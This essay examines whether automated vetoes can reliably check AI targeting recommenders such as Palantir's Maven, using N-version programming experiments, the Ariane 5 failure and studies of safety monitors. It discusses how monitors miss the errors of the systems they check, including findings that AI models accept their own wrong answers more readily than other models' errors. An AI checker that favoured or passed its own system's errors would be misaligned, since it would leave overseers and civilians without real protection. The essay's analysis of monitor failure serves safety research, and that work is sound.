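# Correlated failures between AI targeting systems and the AI vetoes meant to check them

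## How a machine veto fits into the choice of targets

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to help choose what to attack. Software combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and intelligence records, and proposes people, vehicles or buildings as targets. Some proposals will be wrong, and these can kill civilians. Engineers and officials have therefore built or suggested a further automated check, which looks for signs that a proposed target is really a school, a hospital or a home. The check adds less protection if it errs in the same cases as the system it checks. If both rely on one outdated record of a building, both will probably get that building wrong. Engineers call failures correlated when two systems tend to fail together.

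A *recommender* is an AI-enabled system that proposes a person, vehicle or site as a target. A *machine veto* is an automated check that can block a proposed strike or hold it for review, but cannot order one. Both fit into a much older procedure for choosing targets.

### From sensor to approved strike

The United States has released unusually detailed documents on how its forces choose targets. They date from 2015 to 2018, so commands may now use newer versions. The basic manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the work into six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing targets, choosing weapons, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and assessing the damage. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about in advance, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during operations already under way, usually within the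 current 24-hour period, and leaves less time for every step.

For example, an analyst might suspect that the enemy stores missiles in a warehouse on the edge of a city. Satellites and drones photograph it, and radar or intercepted communications may add to the evidence. The warehouse probably has a record in the *target database*, the authoritative military record of what each site is, which staff use to build target lists. The US documents call this the Modernized Integrated Database. Each record carries an identification number, coordinates and a code for the site's function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49610 for an ordinary school. A recommender combines the sensor data with such records and proposes the warehouse as a target.

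People then review the nomination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) describes nominations from commands, services and agencies, and a recommender adds one more source. Reviewers first check that the file meets the standard, and return it with comments if it does not. Intelligence analysts then vet the target by judging how accurate the evidence is and how confident the command can be about what the building is for. In the next step, validation, operations staff and a legal adviser consider whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the limits on force for that operation), and the commander or a senior delegate decides. The warehouse then goes on a target list for planning only, and it needs a second validation, closer to the strike, before anyone may attack it.

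Commanders may skip the vetting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against this and warn that it may significantly increase the operational risk.

The *no-strike list* is separate from the target lists and is a military register of sites that the law of war or US policy protects from attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) puts schools and medical facilities in Category I, the more sensitive of two groups. Staff can draft the list by searching the target database for the relevant function codes, and the finished list must also be kept there. Agencies, aid organisations and coalition partners can report further sites. Whenever a target list or the no-strike list changes, commands must compare them for discrepancies, and in dynamic targeting they must check each target against the no-strike list.

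The list should stop attacks on protected sites and alert planners to protected sites near a lawful target, so that they can change the weapon or the aimpoint. To identify these nearby sites, commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver. According to a footnote in the same instruction, this limit does not set a schedule for refreshing the database records themselves. A site can also lose its protection. For example, a commander may approve an attack on a school if fighters store weapons there.

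In the last step, the commander decides whether to approve the target, with advice from military lawyers. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that planners of the 2015 air campaign in Syria told him approval could take more than 45 days. He blamed a rule that, for some targets, required complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage.

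A machine veto could sit at several points on this path. Directly after the recommender, it would stop bad proposals before they reached the analysts. Between validation and the commander's approval, it could catch errors the reviewers had missed. Just before weapon release, it could use the newest images, but people would have little time to settle a disagreement. It could also sit inside an armed drone, where there may be no person to review a hold.

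### The Maven Smart System

The best-known recommender is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 and used AI to sort through drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Even after they had begun to get some help from it, more than half of its detections were wrong. The technology improved, and in 2022 a US Army corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine, as many as 267 in a day.

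Besides labeling objects in video, Maven now collects radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data, and merges them into one picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officers can request lists of targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by importance. Maven also suggests which unit should strike, with which munitions and from which direction. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Its map marks schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones as well as potential targets, so officers already have some of the information needed for a check on their screens.

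Maven has spread quickly. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cited a Pentagon official's remarks in September that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000. The Pentagon raised the contract ceiling above $1 billion in 2025, and in March 2026 its deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a formal program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. Kraus notes that all the US armed services use it. NATO bought its own version in 2025.

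The pace of Maven's use matters as much as the number of users. Harper reported that it helped US forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in the war on Iran, whose first day included the strike on a school in Minab. Comparing this with Deptula's 45 days for a single target gives only a rough sense of how little time each target can now get, because the Syrian campaign worked under much tighter political limits. Officers are supposed to review every target. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An automated check appeals to people who doubt that human review can keep up with this pace.

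### Two designs for a check

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an early machine veto with funding from the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" for armed robots, with limits that come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The *ethical governor*, named after the device that regulates a steam engine, enforces these limits. It sits between the software that chooses an action and the hardware that carries it out.

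The governor first turns sensor and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is an enemy convoy or that a hospital stands nearby, and tests them against encoded rules. Some rules are prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, and the governor suppresses fire if any of them matches. Others are obligations from the mission orders, and the governor also suppresses fire unless at least one of them requires an attack. If the proposed attack passes both tests, the governor searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that keeps the expected civilian harm below a ceiling, which rises with the military importance of the target. If it finds none, the robot does not fire. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule that caused the block, so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can look for another course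 of action.

Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and its controller ordered an attack. The governor blocked the order because the cemetery fell under the rule on cultural sites. In another, an enemy convoy stood close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permitted the strike. In this case the governor went beyond a veto in the narrow sense, since it also chose how to attack.

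Both scenarios started with the enemy correctly identified. Arkin's team acknowledged that they were assuming robots would one day be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately and estimate the certainty of that judgment. The governor applies its rules to the description of the scene it receives, so if that description labels a school as a barracks, the governor won't apply the rule that protects schools.

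Palantir's Collateral Concern Check is simpler and much closer to everyday use. Arnav Jagasia, an engineer at the company, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it searches data sets for places where civilians may gather within a certain distance of the proposed target. The search always includes the no-strike list. The user chooses the other data sets, the radius and how many checks a target must go through before a strike. Two commands can therefore get very different protection from nominally the same check.

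The search can find only what is in the data. It will miss a school that opened last year and is not yet on any of the chosen lists, however wide the radius. Since the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add newer data, such as mobile phone locations, recent photographs from social media and reports by aid workers. Much of this comes as PDFs, videos and posts, and there is too much for analysts to review in time. Palantir offers AI tools that scan it for signs of civilians, and a user must confirm each finding before it can be used in the check.

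These functions are part of a larger workflow. Palantir's product brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) shows targets as entries that officers move across a board from identification to execution. An administrator can require extra approvals for sensitive targets, and the software can warn of nearby no-strike sites or ageing intelligence. Palantir's developer documentation page *Collateral Concerns* places the checks before a command approves and executes an operation, which is roughly between validation and the commander's approval in the sequence above.

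Fielded tools of this kind advise people. A command can require its officers to run a Collateral Concern Check, but an officer decides what to do about the result. Palantir's engineers insist on this point too. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) makes the same distinction more generally. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack it at once, while a false identification by a support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Similarly, a warning protects only if a person heeds it.

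A binding machine veto, one that would stop a strike until someone with authority lifted the block, is largely a proposal. Arkin's governor is a detailed design for one, but even it allowed operator overrides. In a survey for the same project, 59 percent of respondents thought that an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, though the typical respondent was a young, well-educated man with a positive attitude to robots. An advisory check can at best protect civilians as well as a binding veto with the same information, because people will ignore some of its warnings. The limits of a binding veto therefore also apply to the advisory tools in use today.

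### Two kinds of veto error

A *wrong nomination* is a civilian or other protected person or site that the recommender proposes as a target. The veto commits a *missed block* when it lets a wrong nomination through and a *false block* when it stops a lawful target.

Reducing one of these errors usually increases the other. Doubling the radius of a search makes it cover four times the area, so it will find more schools and clinics. But in a dense city almost every target will have one within range, and officers who get a warning every time may stop reading them. The errors also affect different people. A missed block harms civilians, while a false block makes the attacking force lose an opportunity, which commanders remember. Deptula still regrets that, early in the war in Afghanistan, restrictive rules led US forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. Humans imposed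 that restriction, but an automated one would meet the same complaint, and a veto that blocks too many strikes on lawful targets is unlikely to stay in use.

If a veto performs as well on the recommender's mistakes as it does on protected sites in general, two systems that each err rarely will almost never err together, and nobody has to build a near-perfect recommender. Suppose, for example, that one in a hundred of the recommender's proposals wrongly nominates a protected site, and that the veto fails to recognise one protected site in a hundred. A protected site would then get past both systems once in 10,000 proposals. Over 13,000 proposals, as many as the targets struck in Iran, the recommender alone would produce about 130 wrong nominations, and the veto would let through one or two. If the veto performs worse on the recommender's mistakes than on protected sites in general, it would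 let through more.

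## What it means for a veto to be independent

The recommender errs when it nominates a protected site, and the veto errs when it fails to recognise one. If each errs once in a hundred cases and their errors are independent, they will err together once in 10,000 cases, which is the product of the two error rates. Independence means that a mistake by the recommender makes a mistake by the veto neither more nor less likely.

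Testers can check each system's error rate by examining that system alone, but independence is a property of the pair, and it affects how many wrong nominations get past the veto. Suppose that a recommender screens 100,000 civilian sites and wrongly nominates 200 of them, and that the veto would miss 5 percent of all the sites, or 5,000. Those 5,000 could include anywhere from none to all of the 200 wrong nominations. If the two systems' errors are independent, the expected number is 5 percent of 200, or 10. If the veto misses all 200, it adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about stacking several safety techniques on one AI system: if they all fail under the same conditions, the extra layers give no protection.

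According to *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022), the share of dangers that a self-driving car's safety monitor catches depends on the driving software it monitors. The paper therefore describes as "illusory" the tempting solution of measuring how often the software gets into danger, measuring separately what share of dangers the monitor misses, and multiplying the two. Engineers have a practical reason to want independence, because this calculation would then work, and it takes far less driving than counting the complete car's accidents.

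*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) rejects the same shortcut for software in nuclear plants and aircraft. If each of two differently designed channels fails on one demand in a thousand, it doesn't follow that the pair fails on one in a million, and the true figure will generally be higher. The paper adds that a second channel may still bring a large benefit, which is also true of a veto. A veto that misses 80 of the 200 wrong nominations does much worse than multiplying the failure rates would suggest, but it still stops 120.

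### Ten missed blocks or eighty

Imagine picking one of the 100,000 civilian sites at random. Let R be the event that the recommender has wrongly nominated it, and V the event that the veto would miss it if asked. The probability of both is

P(R and V) = P(R) × P(V | R) = P(R) × P(V) + Cov(R, V)

Here P(V) is the veto's miss rate on civilian sites in general. P(V | R) is the *conditional miss rate*, the share of the recommender's wrong nominations that the veto lets through. The last term, the covariance, is how often the two errors coincide minus how often they would coincide by chance. The equation holds for any two systems. They are independent when the covariance is zero and the conditional miss rate equals the general one.

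With the numbers above, P(R) is 0.002 and P(V) is 0.05. Their product is 0.0001, or 10 sites in 100,000. If the veto instead misses 40 percent of the wrong nominations, the joint probability becomes 0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008, or 80 sites, and the covariance of 0.0007 accounts for the 70 extra sites. Neither system has become less accurate. The recommender still wrongly nominates 200 sites and the veto would still miss 5,000, but the two sets now overlap more. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, divides the actual rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts and calls the result the dependency factor, which is 8 in this example.

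The correlation coefficient, a more familiar statistic, would hide the problem. It divides the covariance by the spread of the two errors, so that 1 means perfect correlation and 0 means none. For the 80 missed blocks it is about 0.07, which most people would read as practically unrelated. The coefficient is low because the recommender errs much less often than the veto. Even if the veto missed all 200 wrong nominations, the coefficient would reach only about 0.2, because the veto's other 4,800 misses would be on sites that the recommender had handled correctly.

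The covariance can also be negative, in which case the veto does better on the recommender's mistakes than on other sites. So a designer could in principle build a veto that does better than an independent one. A commander who chooses between two vetoes by their general miss rates could pick the worse one. A veto that misses 20 percent of civilian sites, but independently of the recommender, lets through 40 wrong nominations, half as many as the veto with the lower general miss rate.

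The figure of 40 percent is invented, but AI checkers can do worse than that on errors made by the system they check. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged, in a fresh session, whether its own earlier answer was correct, and on average the models accepted 71 percent of the wrong answers. To test whether this was just general leniency, the researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had produced them. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how plausible each model's errors were, all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher than for other models' errors. A checker that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept roughly 70 to 90 percent of its own. These were small models, and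 using one model for both jobs is the most extreme form of sharing, so the numbers do not transfer directly to a targeting system.

### Why ordinary tests flatter the veto

A developer who wants to know how good the veto is might draw 1,000 civilian sites from a register and count how many it misses. On average, the recommender would wrongly nominate only two of them. In the example with 80 missed blocks, the veto misses 4.93 percent of the sites that the recommender handles correctly and 5 percent of all sites. The test would therefore show a miss rate of about 5 percent whether the conditional miss rate was 5 percent or 40 percent.

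In use, the veto never receives most of those civilian sites, because the recommender does not propose them. It receives lawful targets and wrong nominations. The recommender has already misclassified every civilian site that reaches the veto, perhaps because army trucks were parked outside a clinic or a high wall surrounded a school. If the same features cause the veto to make the same mistake, the test on ordinary schools and clinics will be a poor measure of how well it works in use.

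*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) concludes that an AI checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss many of those made by the AI system it checks, so testers must use that system's own errors. For a machine veto, this means collecting cases in which the recommender it checks has wrongly nominated a civilian site, and these will be few if the recommender is good.

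The conditional miss rate can also change while the veto stays the same. Terrosi and colleagues simulated a car in city traffic. A neural network drove it, and a monitor built from conventional software triggered emergency braking. The monitor had its own sensor, a laser scanner that the network did not use. Between the second and the fifth stage of the network's training, its own crashes in normal traffic fell from 0.5 to 0.29 per kilometre. But the share of crashes that the monitor prevented also fell, from 76 to 57 percent, because the network had learned to avoid many of the dangers that the monitor handled well.

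Averaged over four levels of traffic, the complete car crashed 0.154 times per kilometre with the earlier network and 0.174 times with the better-trained one. The predicted rate for the better-trained network, assuming the monitor performed as before, was 0.107. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and the researchers present the result as proof that a better-trained network can lead to more crashes, without estimating how often it does. Similarly, a targeting system's conditional miss rate, if measured before an update to the recommender, may be wrong afterwards. A higher miss rate does not always make the pair worse. If wrong nominations fell from 200 to 100 while the conditional miss rate rose from 40 to 70 percent, the number the veto failed to block would still fall from 80 to 70.

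### Separate systems and systems that agree

Independence in this sense describes the two systems' errors on a particular set of cases. Using separate hardware, code and teams can reduce the covariance between those errors, but does not guarantee that it is zero. Separate computers protect against a broken chip, but both will process the same wrong database entry. Separately written code protects against one programmer's slip, but two teams can misread the same ambiguous instruction. In the early experiments that Bishop reviewed, the specification was the major cause of faults that appeared in more than one program.

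Agreement is also a poor guide to independence. If two systems have accuracies p and q and err independently, they will both be right or both be wrong in a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of cases. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes, two observers who are each 95 percent accurate agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance. In the targeting example, the recommender and the veto agree on 94,820 of the 100,000 civilian sites if they are independent, which gives 10 missed blocks, and on 94,960 if there are 80. An eightfold rise in missed blocks therefore raises agreement by about a seventh of a percentage point.

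Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 0 means the systems agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. The measure works well for systems of similar accuracy, but *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the score can never be high when the accuracies differ substantially. For the 80 missed blocks it is only about 0.03, so, like the correlation coefficient, it hides the danger.

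Low overlap between models' errors also needs careful interpretation, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how often the models err. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how well three leading AI models from different companies checked other systems' work. Their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a second opinion from a different model. If overlap means the share of all cases with an error in which both models erred, two independent models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time would overlap by about 5 percent. At an error rate of 30 percent, they would overlap by about 18 percent.

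### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran as a backup, ready to take over at once. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two had identical hardware and software, and their design was almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4.

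One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format with a maximum of 32,767. The number had stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster, and the number exceeded it. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

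The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticised the programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures. An identical backup gives good protection against those, because if a component wears out in one unit, the other will probably keep working. But a design error is present in both units from the start. The same two units could therefore be nearly independent for random hardware failures and completely dependent for design errors, so anyone who calls a veto independent should say which causes of failure they mean.

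A second team might have written different code that saved the rocket, but it could also have made the same assumption about velocity. Both teams would have worked from the same specification for the inertial reference system, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of it. The system's good record on Ariane 4 was misleading because those flights never produced the values that caused the failure. A veto's good score on ordinary civilian sites is misleading in much the same way. The inquiry board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the problem.

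### Why a veto differs from a majority vote

The Ariane backup was meant to keep the rocket flying by replacing the first unit if it failed. A machine veto is meant to block strikes, so a strike goes ahead only if the recommender proposes the target and the veto does not block it. Reactor protection often reverses this rule, so that one system is enough to trigger the action. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which Littlewood and Rushby discuss, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor, which keeps running only while neither does so.

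Another option is a majority vote among three systems. Suppose that each system independently takes 5 percent of civilian sites for military ones and 5 percent of lawful targets for civilian ones. The rules then give these results:

| Rule for approving a strike | Civilian sites approved, per 100,000 | Lawful targets stopped, per 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One system decides | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Two systems must both approve | 250 | 9,750 |
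| Two of three must approve | 725 | 725 |

Requiring both systems to approve protects civilians best but causes many more false blocks. The majority vote reduces both errors but approves almost three times as many civilian sites as the pair. Bishop finds a similar ratio, of up to three, between pairs that shut down on any disagreement and triples that vote. Voting suits systems that must keep working, such as aircraft flight controls. A pair that stops on disagreement needs a safe state to stop in. Holding fire is usually safe for the civilians at the site, but it may not be for soldiers waiting for support.

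Correlated errors also affect majority votes and vetoes differently. Suppose the recommender and a second system both rely on an old record that lists a school as a barracks, while a third system has a new photograph of the playground. In a majority vote, the two mistaken systems outvote the third and approve the strike, but a veto would let the third system block it. Since a veto can only block strikes, adding one that repeats all the recommender's errors leaves civilians no worse off, unless officers review targets less carefully because they trust the veto.

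Adding more vetoes in a row can help, but usually by less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. Unlike systems in a vote, which all judge the same cases, each later veto in a chain judges only what the earlier ones let through, and the errors that remain are the ones best able to fool a veto of that kind. In Han's model, half of all answers are wrong, and each check accepts all the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. If the checks were independent, only 0.2 percent of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between the verdicts of any two checks on a wrong answer, the figure is 4.7 percent, about 20 times as high. Any error that fools every check of one kind will get through no matter how many of those checks a command adds.

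## Experiments with independently written programs, from 1986 to AI coding agents

Researchers can test directly whether separately built programs make different mistakes. They have several people each write a program for the same task, run all the programs on the same inputs, and count the inputs on which two or more fail.

*N-version programming* is a safety method in which several teams separately write a program from the same specification, a document stating what the program must do, and a computer compares the outputs in the hope that their errors differ. Algirdas Avizienis and his colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed it in the 1970s. They borrowed the idea from hardware systems that run three copies of a circuit and use the majority output. Avizienis's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate work would make similar errors at the same point unlikely.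 If three programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a million.

This promised high reliability at low cost, since no single program would have to be especially good. One proponent suggested buying programs by mail from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s Airbus had put two separately written programs in the system that moves the wing flaps and slats of its A310 airliner. If the programs disagreed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed. In both systems a disagreement stopped the action, as it does with a machine veto.

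The early experiments could not show whether the conjecture was true. In two of them, the researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever the programs agreed, so they could not have noticed an error that the programs shared.

### The Launch Interceptor experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large experiment designed to test whether independently written programs fail independently. The experiment used a simplified missile defence problem from an aerospace company. The Launch Interceptor Program receives up to 100 points from a simulated radar and decides whether to launch an interceptor at the object they represent. It tests 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Other inputs determine which conditions matter and how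 to combine them, and the program permits a launch only if every relevant combination holds.

Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program in Pascal. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with one another and answered questions only by email. Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all the programs.

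Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million new random inputs. They estimated that a radar in service would take about 20 years to receive that many inputs of this kind. For each input, they compared the program's launch decision and 240 intermediate values with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure, even if the launch decision was right.

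The programs were individually very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.0007, or about 700 failures in the million tests. The worst program failed 9,656 times.

Even independent programs will sometimes fail together by chance. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independence determines how often:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

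If the 27 programs failed independently, P(none fails) would be the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all of them, where pᵢ is program i's failure probability, and P(exactly one fails) could be calculated similarly. Subtracting both from 1 gives the probability that at least two programs fail on the same input. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a June 2026 post on the blog Shape of Code, calculates that this would happen on 127 of the million inputs. It happened on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic, which measures the excess in standard deviations, was 100.51, and a value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

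Voting still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that a three-program majority vote had an average failure rate of 0.00004. That is 40 failures per million, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the 27 programs had kept their individual failure rates but failed independently, the vote would have failed about once per million.

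Pairs of programs differed greatly in how often they failed together, which the averages don't show. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323. Program 22, also from Irvine, failed on 9,656, the most in the experiment, but on only 36 of the 323. As a check on program 8, program 22 would have been right on 89 percent of the inputs where program 8 failed, while program 20 would have been wrong on all of them, even though its overall failure rate was about a tenth of program 22's.

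### Shared faults and shared difficulties

A fault is a mistake in the text of a program, while a failure is a wrong result on a particular input. Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them appeared in two or more programs. In their preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. Even the student with the most experience of comparable systems, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oak Ridge, made several of the same mistakes as others.

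One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. The fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37.

Other programs shared a fault but rarely failed together. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so the answers differed in borderline cases. Each of the four programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

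In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to their causes and found that apparently different logical errors also made programs fail on the same inputs. Some of these errors were in unrelated parts of the programs. They attributed this to special-case inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, so that programmers make mistakes at different steps but their programs fail on the same input. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown with a mathematical model that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make failures coincide.

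Inspecting the designs of the recommender and the machine veto therefore cannot settle whether they are independent. Even if engineers find no mistake in common, both systems may fail on the same sites. For example, a building that is hard to classify from the air may cause errors in both the recommender's image analysis and the veto's search for signs of civilians, for different reasons. Testers have to run both systems on the same cases and compare the outcomes.

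The effect in this experiment may be unusually large. Bishop points out that the Launch Interceptor Program has many steps where any one of several findings makes the result true. A mistake about one group of radar points therefore shows only when no other group satisfies the condition, and on those inputs the mistakes of all the programs show together. Bishop estimates that this alone could raise the rate of joint failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggests that the Launch Interceptor Program could be something of a worst case.

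### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for years. They mainly complained that Knight and Leveson had not really tested N-version programming. Avizienis wrote of a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the definition in Avizienis's own papers, and that UCLA's experiments had also used students. In the two UCLA experiments with published figures, three-program votes had failed on 10 and 20 percent of the test inputs, compared with 0.004 percent in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs behind the higher figure might have been deliberately difficult. The comparison shows that their students'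 programs were not poor, but not whether a stricter process would have removed the faults those programs shared.

Joseph and the others also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for software that lives depend on. Knight and Leveson agreed that nobody should certify such software this way, but the students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 tests were only meant to keep unsuitable ones out of the experiment. They also doubted that more testing would have done much to find shared faults. An experiment by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson with eight other programs had found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Test designers may well overlook the same special cases as programmers.

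Another objection was that the task left little room for diversity. Its specification was only six pages long, and one student had needed just 327 lines of code, while UCLA's flight control experiment had a 64-page specification and programs of over 1,200 lines. Knight and Leveson considered both tasks small. They wrote that their specification was short because it stated what the program should do and left the method to the programmer. UCLA's, they argued, was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike. UCLA's own report on the experiment supports this argument, as it lists the detailed specification as one reason for the limited diversity.

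The critics' best evidence was that UCLA had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But different faults can also make programs fail together, and UCLA had published no failure rates for this experiment, so nobody could tell whether its programs had failed independently.

Joseph also argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs produce similar wrong outputs. If two of the three programs fail in different ways, all three answers differ and the voter can detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when someone needs one has also failed. In any case, Joseph's point has little force for a veto, because a veto decides only whether to block. If the recommender classifies a school as a lawful target and the veto doesn't block it, the two wrong answers always match.

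### NASA's experiment and a later one in Hong Kong

NASA's Langley Research Center had meanwhile sponsored a larger experiment, with a method that Knight and Leveson describe as close to UCLA's. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues report that 60 programmers from four universities developed and certified 20 programs for an aerospace task. Each program had to calculate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, detecting and ignoring any that were faulty. The group included Kelly, one of the critics. Like Knight and Leveson, it concluded that the failures were not independent.

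Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, list 14 pairs of programs whose joint failures they could attribute to related misconceptions, and 17 pairs whose errors were conceptually unrelated but still caused joint failures. Many of the errors concerned faulty sensors. For example, one team had assumed that four failed comparisons between sensor faces could never occur, and another had handled that case incorrectly. A change in a sensor's status could therefore trigger failures in several programs at once, even if their mistakes differed. Having the teams at different universities did not reliably prevent related errors.

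Estimates of how much voting helped in the NASA experiment vary widely. Bishop gives an improvement factor of only four for an average three-program vote, while Knight and Leveson's figures imply about 30. Walker and Caglayan's table lists how many programs failed on each input, and a direct count from it gives about 13. The estimates differ partly because some describe votes among the 20 actual programs and others describe votes among programs that similar teams might have written. All of them are far below the improvement that independent failures would give for typical programs of this quality.

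The NASA data also partly support the critics. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* counts 61 distinct faults in the 20 programs, of which fewer than 12 percent showed any positive correlation. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would have found them easily. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification. The specification was far from clear, and *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reproduces more than 200 questions that the teams asked about it.

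In 2002, students in Hong Kong repeated the NASA task with the corrected specification. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, reported the results in 2005. Lyu was one of the original critics. Thirty-four teams of four each wrote a program, which had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests before it was run on 100,000 random ones. Thirty programs never failed a random test. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, but there were only 57 joint failures, all involving one badly written program.

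If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, about 63 joint failures would have been expected, so they failed together no more often than expected by chance. Individual pairs, however, differed from this pattern. One pair failed together 25 times when about eight joint failures were expected, and another never failed together when 17 were expected. Only four programs were faulty, so the near match in the total may be a coincidence, but it is still the best evidence for Avizienis's view that a clear specification and thorough testing can remove most shared faults.

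Cai and colleagues put the gain from three-way voting in the earlier NASA experiment at 80 to 330 times, far above the other estimates. They started from a failure rate of 0.069 for a single program, more than ten times Knight and Leveson's rate, which probably explains much of the difference.

This approach suits a targeting veto less well than an aircraft instrument. Engineers can specify exactly what acceleration a program should compute from given sensor readings, and can correct the specification until no questions about it remain, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for recognising a school from imagery, signals and old records. Testing can still remove faults from the rest of the software.

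### AI coding agents as programmers

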